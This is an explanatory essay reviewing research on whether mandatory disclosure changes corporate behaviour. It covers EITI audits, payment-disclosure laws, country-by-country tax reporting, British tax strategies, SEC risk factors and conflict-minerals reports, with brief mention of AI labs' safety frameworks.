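In studies that the EITI commissioned, 73% of the verdicts across all goals were favourable, against 52% in peer-reviewed research and 48% in other independent work. A commissioned study from 2009 observed that people saw the EITI as a success simply because it existed. Another, from 2011, found no difference between members and non-members on indicators of health and education. The secretariat has also been reluctant to specify how transparency should lead to the EITI's broader goals, arguing that it is more useful for the parties to agree on small, practical steps. That may be good diplomacy, but it also fits Meyer and Rowan's account of organisations that keep their goals vague.

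### Azerbaijan and Nigeria

Azerbaijan's leaders saw EITI membership as necessary to attract investment in oil, and the country became compliant in 2009. Sovacool and Andrews (2015), in *Does transparency matter?*, compared governance in Azerbaijan and Liberia before and after compliance, and found that both had done slightly better before compliance. They suggest that the prospect of failure had put pressure on the two governments. Once they had passed, the pressure eased, because the EITI wanted more compliant countries and was unlikely to expel them. The incentive the study describes would apply to any certificate that is harder to earn than to keep, though a comparison of two countries cannot rule out other causes.

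Azerbaijan's government also seriously restricted civil society's part in the process. This undermines a central part of the initiative, because the group that oversees the reports depends on members who are free to criticise them. The EITI now requires that people be able to express opinions about it "without restraint, coercion or reprisal". A government that publishes accurate figures while silencing the people who would use them has complied with the easiest part of the policy. Azerbaijan's treatment of civil society was a case of policy–practice decoupling. The EITI's board eventually downgraded the country to candidate status in 2015 and suspended it in 2017, and the government then withdrew.

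Nigeria's EITI audits for 1999 to 2004 went well beyond a basic reconciliation. They covered physical flows and procedures as well as money, and made public information about an industry that had been almost entirely secret. They found serious irregularities, but nobody was held to account, as Kasekende and colleagues note. Reporting under the EITI has uncovered nearly $10 billion in missing taxes and royalties, a figure that Fenton Villar takes from earlier research. The government has recovered almost half a billion dollars of missing oil revenue, according to an EITI report that Papyrakis and colleagues cite. These figures may not cover the same years, but they suggest that the government has recovered only a small share of the missing money.

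Nigeria carried out its audits, so the failure to act on them was mostly means–ends decoupling. The 2016 EITI Standard narrowed the gap between auditing and acting on the results by requiring multi-stakeholder groups to take steps to investigate discrepancies and address their causes. A country that ignores its audits may now be violating the Standard, not just failing to achieve its purpose.

The EITI's contribution to Nigeria's openness is also unclear. Two studies that Rustad and colleagues review concluded that Nigeria added it to reforms already under way, and that President Olusegun Obasanjo used it to win goodwill in the West. One of the studies found that the process stalled after 2004.

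### Laws that make companies publish their payments

Some oil executives found the voluntary initiative useful as an argument against compulsory disclosure, since they could say that somebody was already dealing with the problem. The European Union and Canada still passed laws requiring it. Norway's rules took effect in 2014, those of Britain, France and Canada in 2015, and those of the remaining European countries in 2016 and 2017. Listed and large unlisted extractive companies based in these countries must publish a yearly report on their websites that breaks down their payments to governments anywhere in the world by project, type of payment and receiving institution.

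Rauter used the staggered start to compare companies that had to publish their payments with companies that did not, such as American and Chinese ones. He took EITI data on payments in 13 host countries from 2010 to 2016 and compared companies extracting the same kind of resource in the same country in the same year. Before the laws, payments by the two groups followed similar trends. Afterwards, the disclosing companies' payments to host governments rose by about 12% relative to the other companies' payments.

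Every host country in this part of the study published EITI reports, so outsiders could already find out roughly what each company paid there. The new reports added detail about individual projects and put each company's payments worldwide in one place. Campaigners used the new reports, and Global Witness wrote a handbook on spotting suspiciously low payments and trained journalists and activists to spot them.

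Rauter's other tests suggest that fear of bad publicity drove the change. Payments rose more among companies that campaigners had already targeted and among those that the business press covered heavily. They also rose more in the most corrupt host countries, where a low payment looks worst. The increase was concentrated in companies that paid mostly through royalties, fees and bonuses, over which officials have discretion, rather than through corporate income tax. This makes it less likely that payments rose because companies invested less and so had less to deduct from their taxable profits.

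However, disclosing companies cut new investment in host countries by 28% relative to their competitors. They also became less likely to bid for oil and gas licences in Africa and won fewer of them, though the evidence on winning is statistically borderline. Their competitors invested more over the same period. When a licence passed to a company not covered by the rules, output per well fell by about 3.5 percentage points compared with licences that passed to disclosing companies. Host countries collected more from disclosing companies, but lost some of those companies' business to less productive competitors, which did not raise their own payments.

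Both effects are real, and they are the clearest evidence from this industry that disclosure can change conduct. They are changes in what companies did, whereas the EITI evaluations mostly measure what people think of governments. The payments don't show what officials did with the extra money, so the old gap between revenue and public benefit remains.

Rauter attributes the damage to investment to the laws covering only some of the competitors. The French oil company Total made the same complaint in February 2020, when it asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, to require similar reports from American firms and "restore a level playing field". Congress had ordered such a rule in 2010. The commission issued it for the third time in March 2021, according to *Stag Hunt* (Nissen, 2021).

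## Country-by-country tax reporting and published tax strategies

Lawmakers have also used several kinds of disclosure against tax avoidance by multinational companies. Banks in the European Union must publish their profit, staff and tax for each country where they operate. Multinationals in other industries with revenue above €750 million must send similar figures to tax authorities in confidence. Large firms in Britain must publish a description of their approach to tax. These rules all target the same conduct, so comparing them gives some idea of which kinds of disclosure change it.

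In profit shifting, a multinational uses the prices its companies charge one another to move profit to low-tax countries. If a subsidiary in a low-tax country charges the others heavily for loans, patents or the use of a brand, much of the group's profit appears there, although most of the work happens elsewhere. Tax law requires prices that unrelated companies might have agreed, but many of these prices are a matter of judgement, so the practice is often legal or hard to challenge. Before country-by-country reporting, a tax authority could see the tax returns of companies in its own country but little of what the rest of the group did.

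### What a country-by-country table exposes

Suppose that a bank has its headquarters and most of its branches in a country that taxes profits at 25%. It has a smaller network in a neighbouring country with the same tax rate, and an office on an island where the rate is 1%. Its table looks like this:

| Country | Staff | Profit before tax | Tax | Profit per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home country | 20,000 | €400 million | €100 million | €20,000 |
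| Neighbouring country | 5,000 | €100 million | €25 million | €20,000 |
| Island | 10 | €300 million | €3 million | €30 million |
| Total | 25,010 | €800 million | €128 million | about €32,000 |

Ten people on the island appear to earn more than a third of the bank's profit. A loan might explain this. If the headquarters gives the island office €6 billion in capital and the office lends the money back at 5%, the headquarters pays it €300 million a year in interest. That interest reduces taxable profit at home, which saves €75 million in tax. The island charges only €3 million in tax on it, so the bank is €72 million better off each year.

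Someone who saw only the totals would notice a 16% tax rate but not where the profit went. The full table shows the island but not the loan, and it doesn't prove wrongdoing, since ten people can legitimately manage a very large investment fund. It does give outsiders a reason to ask questions and tax officials a reason to start an audit.

The bank's managers could end the loan and pay the tax at home. They could also keep the loan and send 200 real employees to the island, which would bring profit per employee there down to about €1.4 million. They could close the office if it no longer served a purpose. If the rules allowed it, they could report the island and other countries together in a single row. Most lawmakers were aiming for the extra tax, but researchers have found companies doing versions of all four.

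### Banks that publish their figures

The EU's rule for banks took effect in 2014, as part of a package of banking laws that followed the financial crisis. Overesch and Wolff (2021), in *Financial Transparency to the Rescue*, found that multinational banks' tax expenses rose relative to those of banks the rule did not affect. The increase was larger among banks with significant activities in tax havens, which had the most to explain. They also used comparison groups from elsewhere in the financial sector and from other industries.

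Joshi, Outslay and colleagues (2020) were more cautious in *Does Public Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?* They found some evidence that banks' financial subsidiaries shifted less profit after the rule, but no solid evidence that the banks' overall tax rates rose. De Simone and Olbert (2021), in *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure*, call the two studies' results mixed and suggest that the effect on banks' tax avoidance was modest.

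European banks were recovering from the crisis in the same years, which could also explain the rise in their tax. A bank can usually set old losses against new profits, so its tax bill tends to rise as those losses run out. If multinational banks had lost more in the crisis than the comparison banks, their tax would have risen faster after 2014 even without the tables. But this would not easily explain why banks in tax havens responded most, so the tables probably had some effect.

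Banks may also have left some havens altogether. In a preliminary analysis, *Real Effects of Public Country-by-Country Reporting* (Eberhartinger, Speitmann and Sureth-Sloane, 2019) found that European banks' presence in the smallest tax havens fell significantly after the rule, compared with that of insurers. However, banks that left could have kept shifting profit by moving the same arrangements to larger low-tax countries that attract less suspicion.

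### Confidential reports and the €750 million threshold

In 2016 the EU extended country-by-country reporting to other industries but kept the reports confidential. The rule followed a recommendation from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that coordinates tax policy. A multinational with more than €750 million in revenue must report its revenue, profit, tax, staff and physical assets in each country and list all its subsidiaries. Tax authorities can share the report with their counterparts in other countries where the company operates.

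The revenue threshold helps researchers identify the rule's effect. A company with €760 million in revenue has to report and one with €740 million does not, although the two are probably similar in most other ways. If tax rates differ sharply on either side of the threshold after 2016 but did not before, the rule is the likely cause. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, avoids comparing very large companies with small ones. But it only measures the effect on companies near the threshold, and the effect on a company the size of Apple may be different.

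Researchers can use more companies if they compare changes over time, in a design called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among companies that must report) − (change among companies that need not)

If the average tax rate rose from 22% to 24% among companies above the threshold and from 22% to 23% among those below it, the estimated effect of the rule would be one percentage point. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. The estimate would be wrong if larger companies' tax rates were already changing differently, so researchers check whether the two groups' rates moved together before the rule.

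The OECD did not choose the €750 million threshold with European companies' tax habits in mind, which makes the comparison more credible. But De Simone and Olbert cite research by Hugger suggesting that some privately owned firms reduced their reported revenue to get below the threshold and avoid the duty. If the most secretive companies do this, those just below the threshold are no longer a fair comparison for those just above it. De Simone and Olbert therefore repeated their analysis without the companies just below it.

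Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, used both designs. Effective tax rates, meaning tax as a share of profit, rose by one to two percentage points among companies that had to report, but Joshi found only limited evidence that these companies shifted less profit. De Simone and Olbert report that Hugger found no change in the tax that affected companies paid. The two results may be compatible, because Joshi's rates come from company accounts, which include money set aside for future tax bills. A company that expects an audit may set aside more money before it pays more tax.

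### Moving the staff to the profit

De Simone and Olbert studied where multinationals invested and hired after 2016 by following their European subsidiaries from 2012 to 2018. They looked separately at Switzerland, Cyprus, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands, whose tax regimes campaigners consider especially favourable.

In those six countries, subsidiaries of companies that had to report increased their investment in physical assets by 1.9 to 2.2 percentage points of total assets more than subsidiaries of smaller companies. Growth in their staff costs rose by 5.2 points more. For the average subsidiary, that meant an extra €13.9 to €16.1 million in physical assets and €4.6 million in staff costs. Across Europe, the differences were at most 0.5 points for investment and 1.4 points for growth in staff costs.

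A comparison of companies near the threshold also showed extra investment in the six countries. But the companies' total investment worldwide did not change, which suggests that they moved assets and jobs there from elsewhere. The increase in physical assets was larger among companies that had paid low tax rates before the rule, and it appeared only among companies with less exposure to exit taxes, which some European countries charge on assets that a company moves abroad.

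Companies seem to have kept their profits in low-tax countries and added enough buildings and employees there to make the profits look earned. Disclosure had an effect, but probably not the one high-tax countries wanted. The OECD's stated aim was to bring profits and economic activity together, and companies can do that by moving either one. Seamus Coffey, who chaired Ireland's budget watchdog, attributed soaring Irish tax receipts to companies being able to have real operations there.

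Companies also simplified their structures. De Simone and Olbert estimate that companies just above the threshold closed 11% to 16% of their subsidiaries in the six countries and 18% to 30% of those in tax havens worldwide. Many of these were probably obsolete entities that would have looked bad in an audit. The rule may also have made investment less efficient, because companies that had to report became less likely to put capital where the opportunities were best.

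The LuxLeaks disclosures about Luxembourg's secret tax deals and the European Commission's cases against favourable tax treatment came in the same years and mattered most to very large companies, so they may explain part of the estimated effects. The comparisons near the threshold reduce this problem. The result for staff costs is less secure than the one for physical assets because it did not hold up when De Simone and Olbert controlled for lasting differences between subsidiaries.

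### Britain's written tax strategies

Britain's Finance Act 2016 requires firms with turnover above £200 million or assets above £2 billion to publish a tax strategy. The strategy must describe how the firm manages tax risk, its attitude to tax planning, how much tax risk it accepts, and how it deals with the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). It need not contain figures. A firm that fails to publish faces a £7,500 penalty, with further penalties of the same size if it is more than six months late. HMRC expected most of the pressure on firms to come from shareholders and the public.

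The oil company Cairn wrote in its tax strategy, "The Group's policy is not to enter into any artificial tax avoidance schemes". Almost any company could sign this statement, because it does not define "artificial". Some firms disclosed more. The packaging company Macfarlane listed all its subsidiaries and their locations, and the fund manager Jupiter published eleven pages, including the geographical distribution of its tax payments. The consultancy RPS's strategy fitted on one page.

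Bilicka, Casi and colleagues studied whether the duty to publish a tax strategy changed what firms wrote and how much tax they paid (*Tax Strategy Disclosure*, 2021). They compared 57 British firms that had to publish a strategy with 63 smaller firms that did not, from 2010 to 2019. They excluded firms large enough to file the confidential country-by-country reports, because those reports began in the same year as the duty and could have changed firms' tax planning on their own.

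Nearly all the firms that had to comply published a separate strategy, but most already discussed tax in their annual reports. The researchers therefore compared annual reports before and after the rule. They classified sentences about tax strategy by hand in a sample of reports, then trained software on these to find such sentences in the rest. They measured boilerplate as the share of three-word phrases in a firm's tax sentences that appeared in at least 5% of reports that year. They measured specificity as the share of words that referred to particular people, places, organisations, times or numbers.

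Firms required to publish a tax strategy added about 2.8 sentences on the subject relative to the comparison group, up roughly half from their earlier average of 5.3. Boilerplate increased significantly, and specificity hardly changed. The requirement had no significant effect on tax rates. The firms that had paid the least tax, at an average rate of 12%, added the most text and more boilerplate, and kept paying about as little.

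The boilerplate result is open to doubt. When a law makes hundreds of firms write about the same four topics, they will share phrases even if every statement is accurate. When Bilicka and colleagues matched firms more closely by size, the increase in boilerplate was significant in only one of four versions. The lack of effect on tax is a stronger finding, though a study of 120 firms could miss a small change. In two of the matched versions, the firms that had to publish paid significantly lower tax rates afterwards.

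The published version covered more firms and reached the same conclusion. It included 69 firms that published a strategy and 137 that did not have to, according to the ESG Initiative at the Wharton School. Media attention to the affected firms increased but their tax planning stayed the same, according to the abstract in NHH's *Top publication by Elisa Casi-Eberhard* (2025). *Qualitative Disclosure as a Tax Enforcement Mechanism* (Xia, 2024), a separate study of British listed firms, also found mostly no significant effect on tax avoidance.

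American multinationals with large British operations also have to publish a tax strategy. Belnap examined more than 600 of these firms in *Brass necks and boilerplate* and found that some gave a lot of information, while many published very short statements with much of the wording copied from other firms. A campaign to shame American firms that had ignored the rule led many of them to comply. Publishing a short, copied statement is ceremonial compliance, and campaigners who count missing documents can make it more common.

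### Why the figures worked better

The bank tables and the British strategies were both public and relied heavily on the threat of embarrassment, but only the bank tables seem to have changed what companies did. This is probably because outsiders can use a figure to challenge a company. A journalist could write a story about a bank that earned €300 million with ten employees, but would have to investigate a firm's affairs to check its claim that it avoids "artificial" schemes. The comparison is imperfect because the bank rule covered a single unpopular industry, while the main British study covered mid-sized firms in many industries.

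An earlier British disclosure rule, which required companies to list all their subsidiaries and where they were, worked better. In 2010 the charity ActionAid showed that about half of the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London stock exchange, had not complied. Almost all of them did so within two years. De Simone and Olbert cite research which found that the companies whose failure attracted attention then cut their tax haven subsidiaries by more than other companies did. The published tax strategies also brought firms press attention, but gave journalists few facts to use.

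The confidential reports show that disclosure can change conduct without publicity. Joshi found no evidence that companies were responding to a fear of leaks. De Simone and Olbert's results were generally similar when they left out listed companies, well-known brands and companies named in LuxLeaks, the groups with the most to lose from bad press. The companies were probably responding to the risk of an audit.

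Tax officials can do more with a company's figures than the public can. A customer who saw the invented bank's table might close an account, but a tax official could challenge the loan and try to recover €75 million a year. Tax officials can also read the banks' public tables, so some of the banks' response may have come from fear of audits rather than embarrassment. Under the earlier rule for when a company gains by changing its conduct, a report to a tax authority matters because it raises both the chance that the company is caught and the amount it then has to pay, while a vague strategy does little to raise either.

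The confidential summaries of internal risk that AI labs send to California are less useful to officials than country-by-country tax reports, because they lack a standard set of figures to compare across companies. A lab's safety framework is more like a British tax strategy, but California can penalise a large lab for breaking its framework, while Britain penalises firms only for failing to publish their strategy.

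### The wider EU duty to publish

The EU decided in 2021 to make large multinationals in other industries publish country-by-country figures too. The threshold is again €750 million, so these companies already report to tax authorities, and any further change in their conduct should show the effect of publication. About 6,000 of them must publish by the end of 2026, according to Soffe (2026). Most first reports cover the 2025 financial year (KPMG, *Navigating the first wave of EU public country-by-country reporting*), so it is too early to measure how publication affects the tax that companies pay.

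Romania started early, with reports for 2023, and the results are discouraging. Aliprandi, Cretu and Valuta (2026), in *Comply, Refuse, or Defer*, collected the reports from individual company websites because no central register exists. They estimate that only 20% of the 569 non-EU multinationals covered by the rule had published a report. Romania has no specific penalty for not publishing. The rule still produced new information, since 160 multinationals published figures for Romania in 2023 and 128 of them had not done so the year before.

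Of the 164 reports in the study, 63 were incomplete. Those of Apple, Nestlé and Procter & Gamble covered only Romania. A non-EU company reports through its European subsidiaries, and if the parent refuses to provide the group's figures, the subsidiary can comply by publishing what it has and saying that the parent refused. Subsidiaries gave this explanation in 35 reports. Another 21 reports relied on a clause that lets companies withhold commercially sensitive data for up to five years, and 11 of these promised full disclosure once the rule applied across the EU. Microsoft and Procter & Gamble have since published fuller reports.

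Even a complete report can omit the country breakdown for most of a company's activity. Companies must give separate figures only for EU countries and for places on the EU's list of "non-cooperative" tax jurisdictions. (Romania adds Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.) They may combine everywhere else in one row, and that row contained 71% of profits and 74% of revenue in the reports that covered more than Romania. If the invented bank had its headquarters outside the EU and its island were not on the list, it could report the headquarters country and the island together as 20,010 employees and €700 million in profit, or about €35,000 per employee. Readers could not tell how much of that profit came from the island.

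The combined row mostly reflects activity in the parent's home country, so it should shrink when EU-based companies start to report. The list of non-cooperative jurisdictions is a more lasting problem. It includes the British Virgin Islands, where companies in the Romanian data reported more than €301 million in profit per employee and an effective tax rate of 1%, but not Bermuda, where they reported €3.5 million in profit per employee and paid no tax. Aliprandi and colleagues cite research showing that listed jurisdictions account for only about 1% of the foreign profits in confidential reports. Their Romanian sample probably understates the problem, because companies that avoid the most tax have the strongest reasons not to publish.

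The Fair Tax Foundation, a British organisation that certifies companies' tax conduct, is more positive about the early reports. In *Research reveals that multinationals are divided on tax transparency* (2025), it judged 56% of 190 reports to be good attempts at openness. The share was 72% for Japanese companies, 71% for British, 43% for Swiss and 40% for American. Companies do not seem to improve with practice, as only a handful tended to do better in the 91 follow-up reports the foundation had analysed by September 2026.

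Some companies may have changed their tax planning before they had to publish anything. Müller, Spengel and Weck (2024), in *How do investors value the publication of tax information?*, found that share prices of affected companies fell around the EU's decision, which suggests that investors expected publication to harm the companies more than confidential reporting did. Soffe and Incerti (2026), in *Anticipatory effects of corporate tax shaming*, compared listed European companies above and below the threshold from 2019 to 2023. After the 2021 announcement, tax rates rose by 5 to 8 percentage points among large companies that faced media scrutiny or had environmental and social ratings. An earlier version of the study found little evidence of an effect across all large companies.

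These are big increases, but in 2021 more than 130 countries also agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15% for multinationals with revenue of at least €750 million. Companies just above the threshold therefore had two reasons to change their tax planning that companies just below it lacked. Media scrutiny would matter less to a company worried only about the minimum tax, so the pattern in Soffe and Incerti's results gives some support to the idea that publicity caused the increases. Researchers who study the reports due this December will find it harder to separate the two effects, because the minimum tax has applied in most of the EU since 2024.

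## Risk factors and conflict minerals: boilerplate in US company filings

American companies make two disclosures to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that investors and campaigners often criticise as uninformative. In the risk-factor section of its annual report, a listed company describes what could harm its business. In a conflict-minerals report, a manufacturer describes its efforts to find out whether the metals in its products helped to fund armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Lawyers have good reasons to keep risk factors vague, while many conflict-minerals reports are vague because the companies do not know whether their metals funded these groups.

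### Why companies list every risk they can think of

Since December 2005, the SEC has required companies to describe in their annual reports "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky". Previously, they had to do this only before selling shares to the public. The SEC tells companies to avoid risks that could apply to any company. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) describes how an SEC reviewer challenged Eagle Materials, which makes building materials, over a brief note that economic conditions might affect its pension assets, calling the note "too broad and generic".

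Securities law gives companies a reason to keep their risk warnings generic. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a company whose forecast turns out wrong if "meaningful" warnings accompanied it. A judge can then dismiss a shareholder lawsuit without asking what the executives knew, so the company doesn't have to hand over its internal documents. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that the risk factors the SEC requires may count as such warnings.

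Suppose a furniture company forecasts 10% growth, but its sales fall because a strike closes the port it imports through, and its shareholders sue. A judge may well dismiss the lawsuit if the company's risk factors mention strikes, but the case could go on for years if they cover thirty other dangers and leave out strikes. A sentence about strikes takes almost no work to add, so the company's lawyers include one, along with sentences about floods, epidemics and the loss of key staff.

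Congress said in 1995 that boilerplate would not earn this protection, and the law firm Katten says it is well settled that warnings that would apply to any company are not enough. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) examined whether judges and the SEC act on that principle. For their 2018 draft, *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, they collected 409 rulings from 1996 to 2015 in which a judge explicitly decided whether a company's warnings were adequate. Judges accepted the warnings in 264 rulings and rejected them in 145.

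When judges rejected warnings, they most often said the company had left out an important risk (51 times). They cited vague or boilerplate language 35 times. In 30 cases, judges counted the length of the warnings in the company's favour. One noted that Motorola's risk factors ran to more than eight pages, and another accepted warnings that were "virtually identical" to language an appeals court had already approved. The SEC's letters also encourage companies to add to their warnings. In a random sample of 200 letters about risk factors, the SEC most often asked for more specific information, but it asked companies to add a risk 57 times and to remove one only seven times.

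### Three ways to measure boilerplate

Researchers need a way to score thousands of filings, and they have developed several. Take two invented sentences from the risk factors of a chocolate maker:

- **Generic:** We depend on a limited number of suppliers, and the loss of any of them could adversely affect our business.
- **Specific:** We buy 70% of our cocoa from Brindle Farms, whose contract with us ends in March 2027.

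Like Bilicka and colleagues in their study of British tax strategies, Hope and colleagues looked for particular names, dates and figures. Their measure is

specificity = number of such items ÷ total number of words

The generic sentence has 20 words and none of these items, so it scores 0. The specific sentence has 17 words and three items (70%, Brindle Farms and March 2027), so it scores 3 ÷ 17, or about 0.18. The average risk-factor section scored 0.054, or about five items per hundred words.

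Cazier and colleagues used a version of this measure and added another, which they call standardisation. For each industry, they listed the three-word phrases that appear in 10% to 90% of risk-factor sections. A sentence counts as standardised if it contains ten or more of these phrases, or if they make up at least 10% of its three-word phrases. The score is the share of a section's words in standardised sentences.

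The generic sentence contains 18 three-word phrases. If five of them ("a limited number", "limited number of", "could adversely affect", "adversely affect our" and "affect our business") are common in the food industry, that is 28% of the total, and the sentence counts as standardised. If the specific sentence contains none, a section made up of these two sentences would be 54% standardised (20 of 37 words). The companies' real filings averaged about 55%.

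Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, removed much of the text common to all companies or typical of the industry, and treated what was left as specific to the company. This method would probably remove most of the generic sentence and the word "cocoa" from the specific one, but keep the supplier's name.

All these scores can mislead. A sentence giving the founder's name and date of birth would score as very specific without describing any risk. Hope and colleagues checked their measure against accounting students' ratings of filings and found a correlation of 0.51, which is reasonable but far from perfect. In Cazier and colleagues' data, the scores for standardised and non-specific language had a correlation of only 0.22, so a company can use its industry's stock phrases and still name its suppliers.

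The invented sentences also show why a lawyer might prefer the generic one. It would count as a warning to investors if the chocolate maker's only sugar supplier went bankrupt, but the specific one would not. Competitors could also learn from the specific sentence which supplier to approach before March 2027.

### Who rewards specific wording

Cazier and colleagues tested whether longer and more generic risk-factor warnings fared better in 144 lawsuits against companies that had filed them. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length cut the estimated probability that a judge would find the warnings inadequate by 7.6%. Moving between the same percentiles from more specific to less specific warnings cut it by 13.7%. Standardised phrasing made no significant difference in court.

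Across about 33,000 yearly observations of companies, those whose risk factors were worded like those of their industry were less likely to receive an SEC letter about them, although the probability fell by only about 0.5% for the same comparison of percentiles. Phrases common across the whole economy made no difference. The researchers attribute this to SEC reviewers specialising by industry and judging each filing against its peers. Large audit firms also help companies' wording to converge. A director at one told the researchers that it keeps a database of risk factors and SEC letters to help clients draft their own risk factors.

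These are correlations, and the generic warnings may have been better in ways the study did not measure. The court results also cover only companies that shareholders sued. Even so, companies that ignored the official advice did not seem to fare worse in court or at the SEC.

Investors do seem to learn something from specific wording. Hope and colleagues studied 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011 and found that share prices moved more in the three days around publication when the risk factors were more specific. The effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity went with 0.08 percentage points of extra movement, compared with an average movement of 4%. The risk factors that companies published in 2006 did not explain price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the rule existed, which makes it less likely that some lasting trait of the companies explains the result.

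The researchers also used reports by analysts at Morgan Stanley, who give an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each company. The gap between these values reliably predicted how far the share price would later stray from the analysts' main forecast, but only for companies with specific risk factors. This result is based on 627 observations from one bank.

A company may still lose by being specific. Companies that spent more on research, and so had more to hide from competitors, wrote less specific risk factors. In the controlled experiments in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*, specific descriptions of a problem's possible causes made people more willing to invest, but specific descriptions of its consequences made them less willing. In many other kinds of risk disclosure, the public would most want to know about the consequences.

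Risk factors do carry some information. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014) offers evidence that companies facing greater risks disclose more of them and devote more space to the kinds of risk they actually face. But a company can describe a risk accurately and still mislead readers about whether it has already happened, for example by writing that hackers "could" steal customers' data when they already have. In 20 of the rulings that Cazier and colleagues collected, judges objected that the "risk" was already under way. According to *Clarifying the Legal Standard for Risk Factor Disclosures* (Today's General Counsel, 2025), courts disagree about when this is fraud, and the Supreme Court left the question open when it dismissed a case involving Facebook.

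### How a regulator's letters changed other companies' text

Brown and colleagues found that the SEC can improve companies' risk factor disclosures without writing to every company. Companies that had received no letter made larger changes to their risk factors the following year if the SEC had commented on those of their industry's leader, a close rival or many of their peers. After a letter to the industry leader, the other companies also included more information specific to themselves, which made them less likely to receive a letter later.

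That last result is in some tension with Cazier and colleagues' finding that specificity did little to prevent SEC scrutiny. The difference may be timing, since a company that responds to a letter sent to its industry's leader is fixing a fault that reviewers are currently looking for. In an ordinary year, a company may be safer if it resembles its peers.

The SEC has also tried to deal with length by requiring companies with more than 15 pages of risk factors to add a summary of up to two pages, according to the American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?* But these studies of risk factors measured text, court rulings and share prices, so they cannot show whether companies managed their risks any better.

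### Reports on minerals that companies cannot trace

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled American financial regulation, had a more ambitious aim. Armed groups in eastern Congo were making money from the trade in tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which manufacturers use in phones, cars and jewellery. Congress hoped that disclosure would push companies to stop buying from these groups, but it did not ban the minerals or penalise companies for using them.

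Under the SEC's rule, a company whose products need any of the four minerals must first make a reasonable inquiry into their country of origin. If it has reason to believe they may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, and not from scrap, it must investigate the supply chain and file a report. The first reports were due in 2014.

Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, analysed every report from the first two years, from over 1,300 corporations. Almost 80% of the companies said they could not determine the minerals' country of origin. Only 1% could certify beyond reasonable doubt that their products were free of conflict minerals. Companies with more suppliers, or with subsidiaries in more countries, found it harder to declare their products conflict-free.

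The metal in a phone passes from a smelter to a trader, a component maker and a circuit board maker before it reaches the phone company. The smelter melts together ore from many mines. In *80% Of Companies Don't Know If Their Products Contain Conflict Minerals* (2017), Kim and Davis blame decades of outsourcing for this lack of knowledge. Ford once made its own steel and glass beside its assembly line, while Apple works with at least 200 suppliers and 242 smelters and refineries.

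The campaign groups Global Witness and Amnesty International (2017) judged that almost 80% of the companies that filed the first reports had failed to do the minimum the law required. Around 85% had not contacted the smelters or refiners that processed their minerals, which suggests that some companies did not know where their minerals came from because they had not asked. But Kim and Davis found that spending more on the investigation did not significantly improve a company's chances of certifying its supply chain, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Conflict minerals and firms' ignorance over their supply chains*. Intel, which an advocacy group had praised as the only one of 155 companies with a conflict-free product line, acknowledged in its 2016 filing that it could not certify all its products.

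The rule also became weaker after companies began to prepare for it. In April 2014, an appeals court held that forcing companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated their right to free speech. The SEC's staff then told companies that they did not have to label their products, and that they needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product conflict-free. In 2017 the staff said that they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left out the description of their investigation. *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* reported that industry sources had told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that companies may be filing incomplete reports, or none, because they expect no enforcement.

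GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the agency's final required review of the rule, was published a decade after the first filings. The number of companies filing fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose slightly to 1,017 in 2023. In a random sample of 100 of the 2023 reports, an estimated 94% of companies had investigated their supply chains, according to Cooley PubCo (2024), a law firm's blog. Of those, 62% could not determine where the minerals came from. Only 15% could say whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of them reported that the minerals had not.

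Most companies rely on surveys that pass from supplier to supplier. Some suppliers do not reply, and others list the smelters used for all their products, not just the ones the company bought. A company can therefore carry out the whole procedure and report honestly on it but learn little, which is closer to means–ends decoupling than to ceremonial compliance.

### Cleaner supply chains

The reports did change what companies bought. *The Real Effects of Conflict Minerals Disclosures* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,068 filings from 1,033 companies. It found that the average share of conflict-free smelters and refiners in a company's supply chain rose from 44.6% in 2014 to 81.9% in 2018. The share of companies with a policy of avoiding conflict minerals rose from 45% to 64.5% between 2014 and 2016. Both measures improved more among companies whose reports attracted more attention.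 For every 100 downloads of its report from the SEC's website, a company had a 1.2% higher share of conflict-free smelters and was 4.5% more likely to adopt a policy.

These figures have no comparison group because they come from companies that had to file. A company's share could also rise because its existing smelters passed an audit. But that would also be a change in conduct, and so many smelters probably would not have sought audits without pressure from their customers. Industry sources told GAO that the rule had encouraged companies to investigate their supply chains and consider dropping suppliers that did not cooperate. The certification itself is the weaker point, because United Nations investigators and Global Witness have reported that smugglers pass illicit minerals into the official supply of tin, tantalum and tungsten, despite schemes that tag bags of ore at the mine.

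### Violence in Congo

GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced the likelihood or number of violent events in eastern Congo. It compared the areas that the rule was likely to affect most with other areas from July 2004 to December 2022, controlling for mineral prices, rainfall and earlier violence. In the average affected territory with small-scale gold mines, the likelihood of a violent event in a given month rose by 43% to 95% compared with the period before the Act. GAO found no similar increase around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, and concluded that the rule probably had no effect on violence in neighbouring countries. The SEC disputed some of the methods, but GAO's adjustments did not materially change the results.

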